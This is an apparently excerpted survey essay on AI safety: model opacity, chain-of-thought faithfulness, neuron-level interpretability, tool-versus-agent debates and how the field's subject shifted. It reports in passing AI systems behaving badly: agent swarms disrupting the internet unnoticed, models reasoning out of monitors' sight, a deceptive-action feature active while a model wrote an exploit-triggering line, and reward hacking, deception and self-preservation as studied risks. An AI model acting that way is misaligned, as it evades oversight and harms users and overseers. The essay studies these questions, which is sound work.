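A model with high throughput can still be slow to answer. At this rate, a model that writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies takes five minutes, and a person might well answer a simple question sooner.

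Speed is not unique to learned systems either. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second in 1997, mostly by following rules that people had written. But today's fast output includes essays, code and actions on the internet, which somebody has to read to check. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* wrote in October 2026 that swarms of agents from leading companies had caused disruption on the public internet that summer, often without the companies' knowledge. The agents' speed may be part of the reason the companies often didn't know, though poor monitoring would also explain it.

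### Opaque

A bank customer may be unable to find out why a program refused a loan for quite different reasons. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguished three kinds of opacity:

- Secrecy: the owner hides how the system works, to protect a business or to stop people from gaming it.
- Lack of expertise: the code is available, but most people can't read code.
- The scale and form of learned models: even an expert with full access can't follow the calculation, because its steps don't correspond to steps in human reasoning.

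Secrecy is the easiest source of opacity to end, but companies have added to it. Many current models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. OpenAI has not published the raw text since its first such model in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that people could look at it. The company had actually released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

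Programming expertise helps less with understanding AI systems than it used to. A programmer can explain MYCIN's rules to someone who can't read code, but the only readable code in a language model is the code that trains and runs it.

The third kind of opacity remains in models with public weights, where the other two are gone. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and examine every number in it. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from 2023, explains that researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

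Quanta Magazine describes several experiments suggesting that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is not a reliable guide to how it reaches its answers. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. Kambhampati's group replaced correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal task did not fall. In a 2025 study of open models, between 30% and 60% of the written steps had almost no effect on the answers to mathematics questions. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it examined nevertheless treated the chain of thought as a way of interpreting a model.

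A model's written reasoning still has some value despite these results, which come largely from smaller models and artificial tasks. But it is becoming less informative in the newest models as well. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

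Burrell's list is about how a system reaches its output, but in 2026 the output itself could be hard to understand. Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…* that mathematicians were still trying to understand OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in late September. A computer can confirm that every line of a proof follows from earlier ones even when no one can yet explain the idea behind it.

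### How far researchers can read a network

Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network by examining its internal computations. The single neuron is the obvious place to start, but for years this approach seemed hopeless because some neurons respond to unrelated things. In Inception v1, an image network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and Anthropic (2023) concluded from examples like this that neurons were not natural units for people to study.

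The leading explanation was that networks store concepts in combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this gains nothing, but 10,000 neurons form almost 50 million. If networks work this way, a single neuron can't be interpreted on its own, and researchers must first train another network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

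In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped find some of the original examples, now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share. In language models, neurons seem to acquire their odd mixtures by starting with one idea and extending to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

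Cammarata counts positive and negative activations of a neuron separately, calling each a pole. By a preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the models, the tools and the standard all changed. Cammarata also acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

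Two follow-up studies in November tested the idea more carefully. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations at each step in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That is easy for a neuron that responds to Colorado, since random text rarely mentions it. A harder test used the descriptions in place of the neuron, word by word, and this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. The team acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic.

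*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, which the existing automatic description of the neuron had missed. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact.

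So researchers can probably read the parts of a network much better than they believed in 2023. But knowing which neurons promote "John", "Gospel" and so on doesn't explain why a model decided to deceive a user or gave up on a task. Cammarata's 90% was a count of neurons with a recognisable job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, but he seems to have meant something closer to a full account of what the model does, so the two estimates may be compatible. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, and Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

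The size of larger models also weakens the case for optimism about understanding them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in error to the same 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that someone tracing one word of its output would have about twenty times as many to examine. Some simple tasks involve few neurons, though. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needed about 100 to control a grammar task.

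The neurons in all this work belong to one type of layer. An inventory of them doesn't describe a language model's attention layers, which move information between words. Most of the results come from open models, and nobody outside the companies knows how well they carry over to private designs. Researchers may also see meaning that isn't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show it responding to human emotions.

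Partial understanding can still be enough for safety work. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of an altered model with the same neuron in the original version, which helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but over the past year it has turned to uses that could help within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

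### Do such systems only recombine what they have read?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in 2021 by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is mostly about the costs of large language models and the biases in their data. The passage that made it famous describes a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. People have since used "stochastic parrot" to claim that the models don't understand anything and, separately, that they can't produce anything that wasn't in some form already in their training data.

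Mathematics is a good test of the second claim because we can check whether a theorem is new, and a computer can check the proof. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

The exponential time hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some choice of values meets every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all for 100 variables could take about 10³⁰ attempts. Researchers had found much better algorithms, which took roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, or several hundred billion for 100 variables. But each extra variable still multiplied the work by a fixed factor. The hypothesis held that somebody might get this factor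 below 1.31, but that no algorithm could get it below some number greater than 1.

The title of Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, states the refutation. The notation o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so the average factor per variable shrinks towards 1 as the puzzle gets larger. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof that Lean checked. The result doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because an algorithm can beat every fixed factor and still be too slow for large puzzles.

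No model could have copied this from its training data. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis for more than twenty years as an assumption in showing that other problems are hard, so a system that only repeated the literature would have described the hypothesis as probably true.

A defender of the parrot view can answer, perhaps correctly, that the algorithm recombines known techniques in a new order. Two companies' models reached the same result in the same month, which might mean that the necessary techniques were already available, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. But most human mathematics also recombines known techniques. If "recombining" includes disproving a central hypothesis, we can't use the word to identify what such systems can't do. Recent models have also learned from more than human text, since developers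 train them on problems with checkable answers and reward successful attempts.

Kambhampati defends a more careful version of the sceptical view, which isn't refuted by models proving theorems. In Quanta Magazine he calls OpenAI's unit distance result a sign of "wondrous times" and accepts that the models work, but he doubts that they usually apply a general procedure. His working hypothesis is that they do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, the model has absorbed vast numbers of worked examples, and the text it writes before answering makes a suitable continuation more likely, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory. The content of that text doesn't matter greatly, which fits the experiments with dots and wrong reasoning. The account also explains why models have improved most at mathematics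 and code, where a computer can mark millions of attempts.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries that AI models may get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Her own research found models using superficial shortcuts to solve visual puzzles. A shortcut can fail when the situation changes, and someone who sees only correct answers can't tell when that will happen.

Bubeck dismisses much of the evidence. He says a well-known negative study from Apple in 2025 reflected a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that OpenAI's models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. Sceptical researchers agree that failures in small open models may not carry over to the best private ones. Outsiders can't easily check whether they do, because the companies keep the workings of those models secret.

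Machine-checked mathematics can't settle this dispute. Lean rejects a wrong proof however the model produced it, so the published theorems don't show how often the same model reasons badly. If Kambhampati is right, models should become noticeably less reliable on unfamiliar questions in fields where nobody can check answers automatically, such as medical advice or foreign policy. Wrong answers also take longest to discover in those fields.

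## AI as a tool or service rather than an agent

A route planner can print directions and let a person decide whether to follow them, or it can use the same calculation to steer a car. Since 2012, several researchers have argued that AI safety has paid too little attention to this difference because the field pictured advanced AI as one general agent, like the machine in the classical argument. Some would keep powerful AI from acting at all. Others accept AI that acts but expect its job, or the institutions around it, to limit what it does.

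### Systems that answer but don't act

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed Yudkowsky's organisation, which used that name at the time. He complained that its researchers assumed a general AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

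In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can separate calculation from action in almost all existing software, so he thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default too. Such a tool has no goal that deceiving its user would advance. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the review, includes his answer to the worry that a good adviser must actively gather information. He says the tool can work with the data it has and recommend collecting more.

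If Karnofsky is right, there is less reason to fear a machine that works against its users and more reason to fear bad advice. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes a tool that is asked to prevent human suffering and offers two plans, killing all humans or curing all diseases. That choice is easy, but a real plan might be too long for anyone to check, and its summary might omit the drawback people would care about most. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan might be to put the AI in charge, since it may be the most capable resource its owners have. Someone would still have to approve that plan, so the argument shows why the owners might be tempted to give the tool control, not how it could escape theirs.

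Karnofsky's proposal is harder to apply to a trained network, because there may be no separate "execute" step for a programmer to delete. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes training a system to be non-agentic from the start. The proposed "Scientist AI" would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

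Suppose an agent is about to delete some files. Under one theory, which has a 90% probability of being correct, the chance of serious harm is 1%. Under another, which has a 10% probability, it is 50%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. If the owners accept a risk of up to 2%, a Scientist AI acting as a guardrail would block the deletion, but a system that used only the likelier theory would allow it.

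Bengio and colleagues also worry that a predictor could become accurate by influencing events. A forecast that a candidate will win might persuade people to vote for that candidate. As one remedy, they suggest asking what would happen in an imagined world where the Scientist AI doesn't exist. They also want its training objective to be independent of the system's effects on the real world. Because that objective has a single best solution, they expect more computing power to make the system more accurate and safer.

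The plan fails if training produces hidden agency, or if the probabilities aren't accurate enough to rely on. The accuracy problem gets worse as the number of actions grows. If a guardrail lets through a million independent actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Bengio and colleagues put loss of control first among the risks, especially deception and self-preservation by AI agents. Misuse remains possible, since a true answer can help someone build a weapon, although they suggest that a second copy of the system could withhold some outputs.

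### Limits set by the job or by institutions

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pictured advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that do tasks such as translating text, designing machines and testing software. In his account, some of the systems develop new services when people ask for them, so the collection as a whole can do anything an AGI could. Some of the systems are agents, but with limited jobs.

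Translation is Drexler's main example of a safe service. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history and psychology, but its job ends when it has translated the text. Making it better at that job leaves less computation for anything else, so it would have no spare capacity to plan world domination. Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that intelligent machines need not seek power. If intelligence can serve almost any goal, it can serve the goal of finishing a small task by a deadline, and gaining resources or resisting shutdown would only hinder that goal.

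Drexler still thought an intelligence explosion was possible, because AI research consists of tasks, such as designing chips and testing training methods, that people can automate one by one without building a machine that rewrites itself. In this view, a single runaway agent is less of a concern than addictive products, rapid economic disruption and criminals with powerful services. Drexler also warned that linked services might behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people could use the services to build dangerous agents. The view is wrong if general agents offer something valuable that a set of services can't, or if one system trained on everything does better than a combination of specialized systems.

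Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the design of an AI system matters less than how society adopts it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should control. By "normal" they mean that AI's large effects come from products and from changes in how people work, which take decades even if the underlying methods improve quickly. They also count electricity as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

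Their evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime. Most rely on statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

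This view emphasizes accidents, misuse and inequality. It plays down the risk that a misaligned AI takes over, because the two researchers think people can control AI without aligning it, by using limits outside the system. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that controlling AI this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Scott Alexander disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He argues that control without alignment is not enough, and that being "speculative" is not a good reason to give a risk low priority.

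Narayanan and Kapoor made some testable predictions, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that these predictions have failed or soon will.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how slowly society changes, not about what AI can do, so the failure of both predictions would not refute it. They say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. A better test is whether hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions hand over important decisions to AI within a few years.

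### Why tools might turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2016) argued on grounds of economics and learning that tools would lose to agents even if everyone agreed that tools were safer.

The economic part starts from the claim that customers would rather have a task done for them than get help doing it. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to arrive and would rather not drive at all. A tool also needs a person to act on its output, which limits its speed. Suppose software and a human reviewer each spend five minutes on a decision. Making the software ten times faster cuts the total from ten minutes to five and a half, and even instant software would only halve it, because the reviewer still takes five minutes.

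The reviewer's checks may also become worthless. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a computer. In the early years their judgement improved the computer's play. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

A system learns faster if it can choose its own examples. Suppose it has to find a melting point somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether a sample melted at one temperature. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests narrow the answer to about one degree. If it tests random temperatures, it would typically need a thousand or more tests to get that close.

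Gwern extends this argument to other choices, such as which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute and how to design the network. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had reached. Finally, Gwern argues that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as any tool. Tools would then be less useful and less intelligent than agents, and people who used agents would outcompete people who didn't.

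Yudkowsky had earlier made the similar argument that an AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think", in a passage that Karnofsky quotes and calls vague. Gwern's version is much more specific, but it uses "action" for both internal choices about computation and acts in the world. When a network allocates more computation to some words in a sentence, nothing outside the computer changes. A system could make millions of such choices and still leave every purchase and email to a person. So the argument shows that a good tool will make many internal choices, but not that it must act in the world.

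Gwern replies that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment. Google Maps changes traffic because so many drivers follow its advice, though a driver can still ignore it. Drexler's stronger answer is that learning and use can be separate. Developers can let a system explore freely during training, then release a fixed version with a narrow job. For example, self-play made AlphaGo better at Go without giving it any other task.

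### Who decides what to deploy

The economic argument is about what people will want, but people still have to decide what to deploy. Karnofsky had already considered that teams might race to build agents to gain power. He thought anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore a theory of how to make agents safe, and that the remedy was therefore security measures to stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly reject the idea that technology determines its own future. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators let automated trading continue but added circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

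Drexler expected competition to push people to let AI make fast tactical decisions, on battlefields for example. People have less reason to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher and there is usually time for a person to consider advice.

Gwern concedes that laws and fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents, or stop it in places, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described this pressure in ordinary work. He would write a program to answer a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible, without ever deciding to give up control. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI companies are building agents because their users want them.

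By 2026 this part of Gwern's prediction had largely come true. Companies sell agents that write software, use websites and work for hours without supervision. People chose to deploy these agents but did not always stay in charge of them, as the agent swarms of that summer showed.

### One model for many jobs

The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do whole jobs, rather than how well they advise people. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in a paper of the same name. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

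This counts against the expectation that AI would remain an adviser. It is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish between what a system can do and what it does reliably. A system whose work fell short on most projects would need a lot of checking. The index also doesn't measure how many clients hire an AI. The essay's figures on use are too old to help, since they come from August 2024, when generative AI assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of American working hours.

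The index fits Drexler's picture better than it first appears. A freelance project is a bounded service because it has a brief, a finished product and an end. The system doing the work is also an agent, since it plans, uses tools and corrects its mistakes with little direction, but Drexler allowed for agents of this kind.

Drexler was wrong, or at least early, about how developers would build AI systems. He expected broad ability to come from combining separately trained specialists, and saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system to both drive a car and hold a witty conversation. Today companies train one general model and sell it for thousands of purposes. Some of these networks do have specialised parts, and Drexler described an early translation system whose parts divided the work without anyone telling them how. But he pointed out that putting a complex task inside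 a single black box hides how the system organises the work.

A general model sold for many tasks has features of both a service and an agent. Customers buy it as a service, and its weights usually stay fixed between releases, as Drexler expected. During a long task, it behaves much more like the agents that Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about, though its goal usually ends when the work is done.

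Much of Drexler's reason for confidence doesn't carry over to general models. A specialist translation system might be unable to break into computers, but a general model that translates letters may have that ability in the same weights, with only safeguards and permissions to prevent its use. Drexler also wanted independent systems to review each other's work, but if a company uses one copy of a model to do a job and another copy to check it, both may miss the same mistake.

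## Whether the field changed its subject

The general models that companies built instead of Drexler's specialists already count against part of the idea that AI safety has moved from human-level general systems to fast, opaque pattern-learners. The idea combines three claims, and each could be true without the others:

- **Method:** researchers used to leave open how advanced AI would work, or hoped for a design that people could write down and analyse. Now they assume a trained network.
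- **Scope:** they used to worry about general systems and now worry about narrow ones.
- **Aim:** they used to measure AI against human ability and have stopped doing so.

The claim about method is mostly right. The claim about scope is close to the opposite of what happened. The claim about aim is probably wrong too, but it is harder to test, because researchers often kept their long-term worries out of their papers.

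### What "AI" meant in the key texts

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the goal of AI research as understanding intelligence and creating a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind", with human level as the explicit reference point. Human level mattered less in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where "AI" covers optimisation processes in general. The chapter's draft opens with a warning that people "conclude too early that they understand" AI. Yudkowsky considered a trained network as one of the possibilities.

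Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) leaves the method just as open. It considers several routes to a superhuman intellect, including AI software, simulated brains and biologically enhanced people.

Three texts from 2016 assume machine learning, but they have different systems in mind. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI systems. Their running example is a cleaning robot, and it illustrates all five of their research problems:

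- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (side effects).
- It might cover its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- Its owner can't check every piece of rubbish it throws away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight).
- While trying out new ways to mop, it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

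Nothing here requires the robot to be as clever as a person.

Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, addressed some of the same problems but set a much stricter standard. It required solutions to work for machine-learning systems "much more capable than the systems that exist today", so it rejected any solution that depends on the system not discovering some fact. This would rule out an off switch that works only if the system doesn't know about it.

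In November of that year Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, argued for studying "prosaic AGI". He meant AGI that people build with roughly current methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Alignment research that assumes AGI will be built this way became known as prosaic alignment.

Later texts kept the assumption. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), is about machine learning, especially large models. Much of it concerns ordinary engineering goals, such as making models handle rare events and noticing when they misbehave. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo and two colleagues (2022), restates nearly all of the classical argument. It argues that if people trained an AGI the way they train today's best models, it might learn to deceive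 its trainers and seek power.

By 2026 companies were writing such documents about existing systems. Anthropic's account of its model Claude Mythos Preview reports that an internal feature representing "concealed or deceptive actions" was active while the model wrote a configuration line that triggered an exploit.

| Text | How the AI comes about | Range | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
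| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Left open | General | At human level or far above |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Left open | General | Far above |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Machine learning | Any, with a cleaning robot as the example | Not needed |
| Taylor et al., 2016 | Machine learning | Broad | Far more capable than the systems of 2016 |
| Christiano, 2016 | Machine learning, with no new ideas | General | At human level or above |
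| *Unsolved Problems*, 2021 | Machine learning, especially large models | Narrow and general | Not the main standard |
| *Deep Learning Perspective*, 2022 | Deep learning | General | At human level or above |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, 2026 | A network that exists | General | Tests of particular abilities |

The column on method changes around 2016 and never changes back. The other two columns have no such break.

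### From theorems to game-players to language models

MIRI's research in the 2010s is the best example of the older approach. In 2013 the institute turned from public outreach to mathematics and tried to describe how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions, work that later became known as agent foundations. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, said in 2015 that the question guiding this work was what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". The idea was that people who can't say what a safe agent would do with unlimited computing power probably can't say what it would do on a real machine.

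After safety researchers accepted that AGI would be a trained network, many still didn't expect it to be a language model. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recalls that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, the few people there who took AGI seriously mostly expected it to need some kind of body. One team was building a large virtual world, called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat each other, repeating parts of evolution. Hardly anyone worked on language, and those who did were teaching characters in game-like worlds to follow instructions.

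Researchers could also work on neural networks without being confident that they would lead to AGI. In 2016, Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%. But he guessed that an hour of alignment work would be worth about ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, since so little work would have been finished by then. If the chance of such an early arrival is 10%, it gets a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1, compared with 0.9 for a later arrival. Slightly more effort should then go to the early case, even though it is much less likely. If AI does come early, it will probably use methods that people already know, so a researcher could switch to neural networks while still expecting something else to replace them.

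This was a bet that future AI would resemble existing systems, and some people thought it a bad one. A participant in a safety workshop that Open Philanthropy held for its AI fellows compared it to planning for New York in the 1890s, when the city had more than 100,000 horses. A sensible planner would have worked on removing manure, but cars then made that problem irrelevant and brought new ones that nobody had foreseen. Methods for controlling the learning systems of the time might likewise become useless if AI changed again. The bet has been right so far, since the systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent.

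As Ngo points out, though, "prosaic alignment" can mean either aligning prosaic AI or aligning AI by prosaic means. Someone could accept that companies will build AGI without understanding intelligence and still think that aligning it requires that understanding, as Ngo now does. A change in how people expect to build AI therefore doesn't settle which research is worth doing.

Christiano and MIRI disagreed much more about how hard alignment would be than about what AI is. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists his reasons for optimism. He expected systems like current ones to be easier to align than MIRI did, and he thought there were several "saving throws", meaning that if one thing went badly, something else might still prevent a catastrophe. He also had a less demanding goal than MIRI, which wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence. Christiano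 wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them.

### Narrow experiments on the way to general systems

Some evidence supports the claim that the field turned to narrow systems. For several years after 2016, safety researchers did most of their experiments on systems that could do very little. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published a set of tiny grid worlds, similar to simple board games, and an agent trained in such a world is as narrow as a chess program. In one of them, the agent might push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out again.

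But researchers may experiment on one system while worrying about another, just as a biologist who studies fruit flies may care mostly about human disease. Leike and colleagues wrote that they chose their puzzles with very powerful agents in mind, including AGI. They argued that a method that fails in a grid world is unlikely to work in a harder environment.

Language models then closed much of the gap between the two. Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), argued in a passage that Ngo quotes that anyone who can address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". It said that researchers used to have one, because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation", but that such systems were now available. On this account, the field always had the same subject but for a long time could only study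 substitutes for it.

The claim about narrowness fits research on noise and outliers better. This is the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, and much of it concerns classifiers. But most of it probably grew out of ordinary machine learning, not from researchers abandoning general systems. Counting these papers as AI safety makes the field look narrower even if no one changed what they study.

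### Whether human level is still the reference point

*Concrete Problems* barely needs the idea of human-level AI, and it says that readers can discuss accidents usefully without imagining superintelligent agents. But Christiano helped write it five months before he published his case for working on AGI, so the paper alone doesn't show that the field's aim had changed. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, later led OpenAI's work on GPT-3 and co-founded Anthropic. In Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which Ngo quotes, Amodei explains that OpenAI looked for "things that aren't AGI" that shared some of AGI's opportunities and difficulties, to prepare for "the bigger leagues".

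Researchers also had reasons not to talk openly about AGI and its risks. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, wrote in a comment on Ngo's essay that researchers asked about existential risk were supposed to call it science-fiction alarmism and say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. By this account, it took months of internal argument to relax the practice, because middle managers who didn't know that AGI was plausible soon resisted the change. An AI professor who worked on alignment in those years similarly remembers presenting a sanitised version of safety, with extinction left out, to other machine-learning researchers. These are two people's memories, but they are a reason to treat the absence of AGI from a paper as weak evidence of what its authors cared about.

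Recent company documents still measure AI against human ability, though usually for one job at a time. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in October 2024, one threshold for stricter safeguards was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

Some plans now don't compare AI systems with human level at all. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, described one such plan in a long reply to Ngo. He numbers successive systems AI-1, AI-2 and so on. Each must not take over, and must be useful and honest enough to help people make the next one safe. A system below human level might be dangerous if people rely on it too much, and one above it might be acceptable if the safeguards have kept pace. Ngo objects that nobody gets a clear signal of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan can seem to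 be working until it fails.

So the aim remains, but it has become less uniform, and newcomers may not share it. One commenter on the same essay doubted that the average participant in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, knows the main arguments about extinction well, though nobody in the discussion offered data on this.

### A change in the argument rather than the subject

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) describes a change in the reasons people give for worrying about AI, which is easy to mistake for a change of subject. The argument in *Superintelligence* relies on a sudden jump in ability, which lets a single system get far ahead of everyone else and stops people from solving the alignment problem by trial and error. Christiano and Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, later dropped the jump but kept the focus on alignment, arguing that misaligned AI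 could stop human values from shaping the future even if progress was gradual. Others gave reasons that don't involve alignment, such as misuse or a greater chance of war between major powers.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds that people often confuse a sudden jump with fast but continuous progress. If a system's ability, on some scale, doubled every month, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months without ever jumping. Observers would have warnings along the way but little time to act on them. Some of the apparent disagreement between earlier and later writers may be about this distinction.

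It is also unclear how new the later arguments were. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay suggested that the people making them had already been around, and that the field had only started to count them as insiders. The commenter also noted that one of the "recent" worries, an arms race, makes most sense if people expect a sudden jump that would reward whoever gets there first. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues described their institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Christiano and Grace rejected the idea that an explosion was a necessary step, but they were still writing about AI that could take control of the future from humans.

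### Counting events and papers

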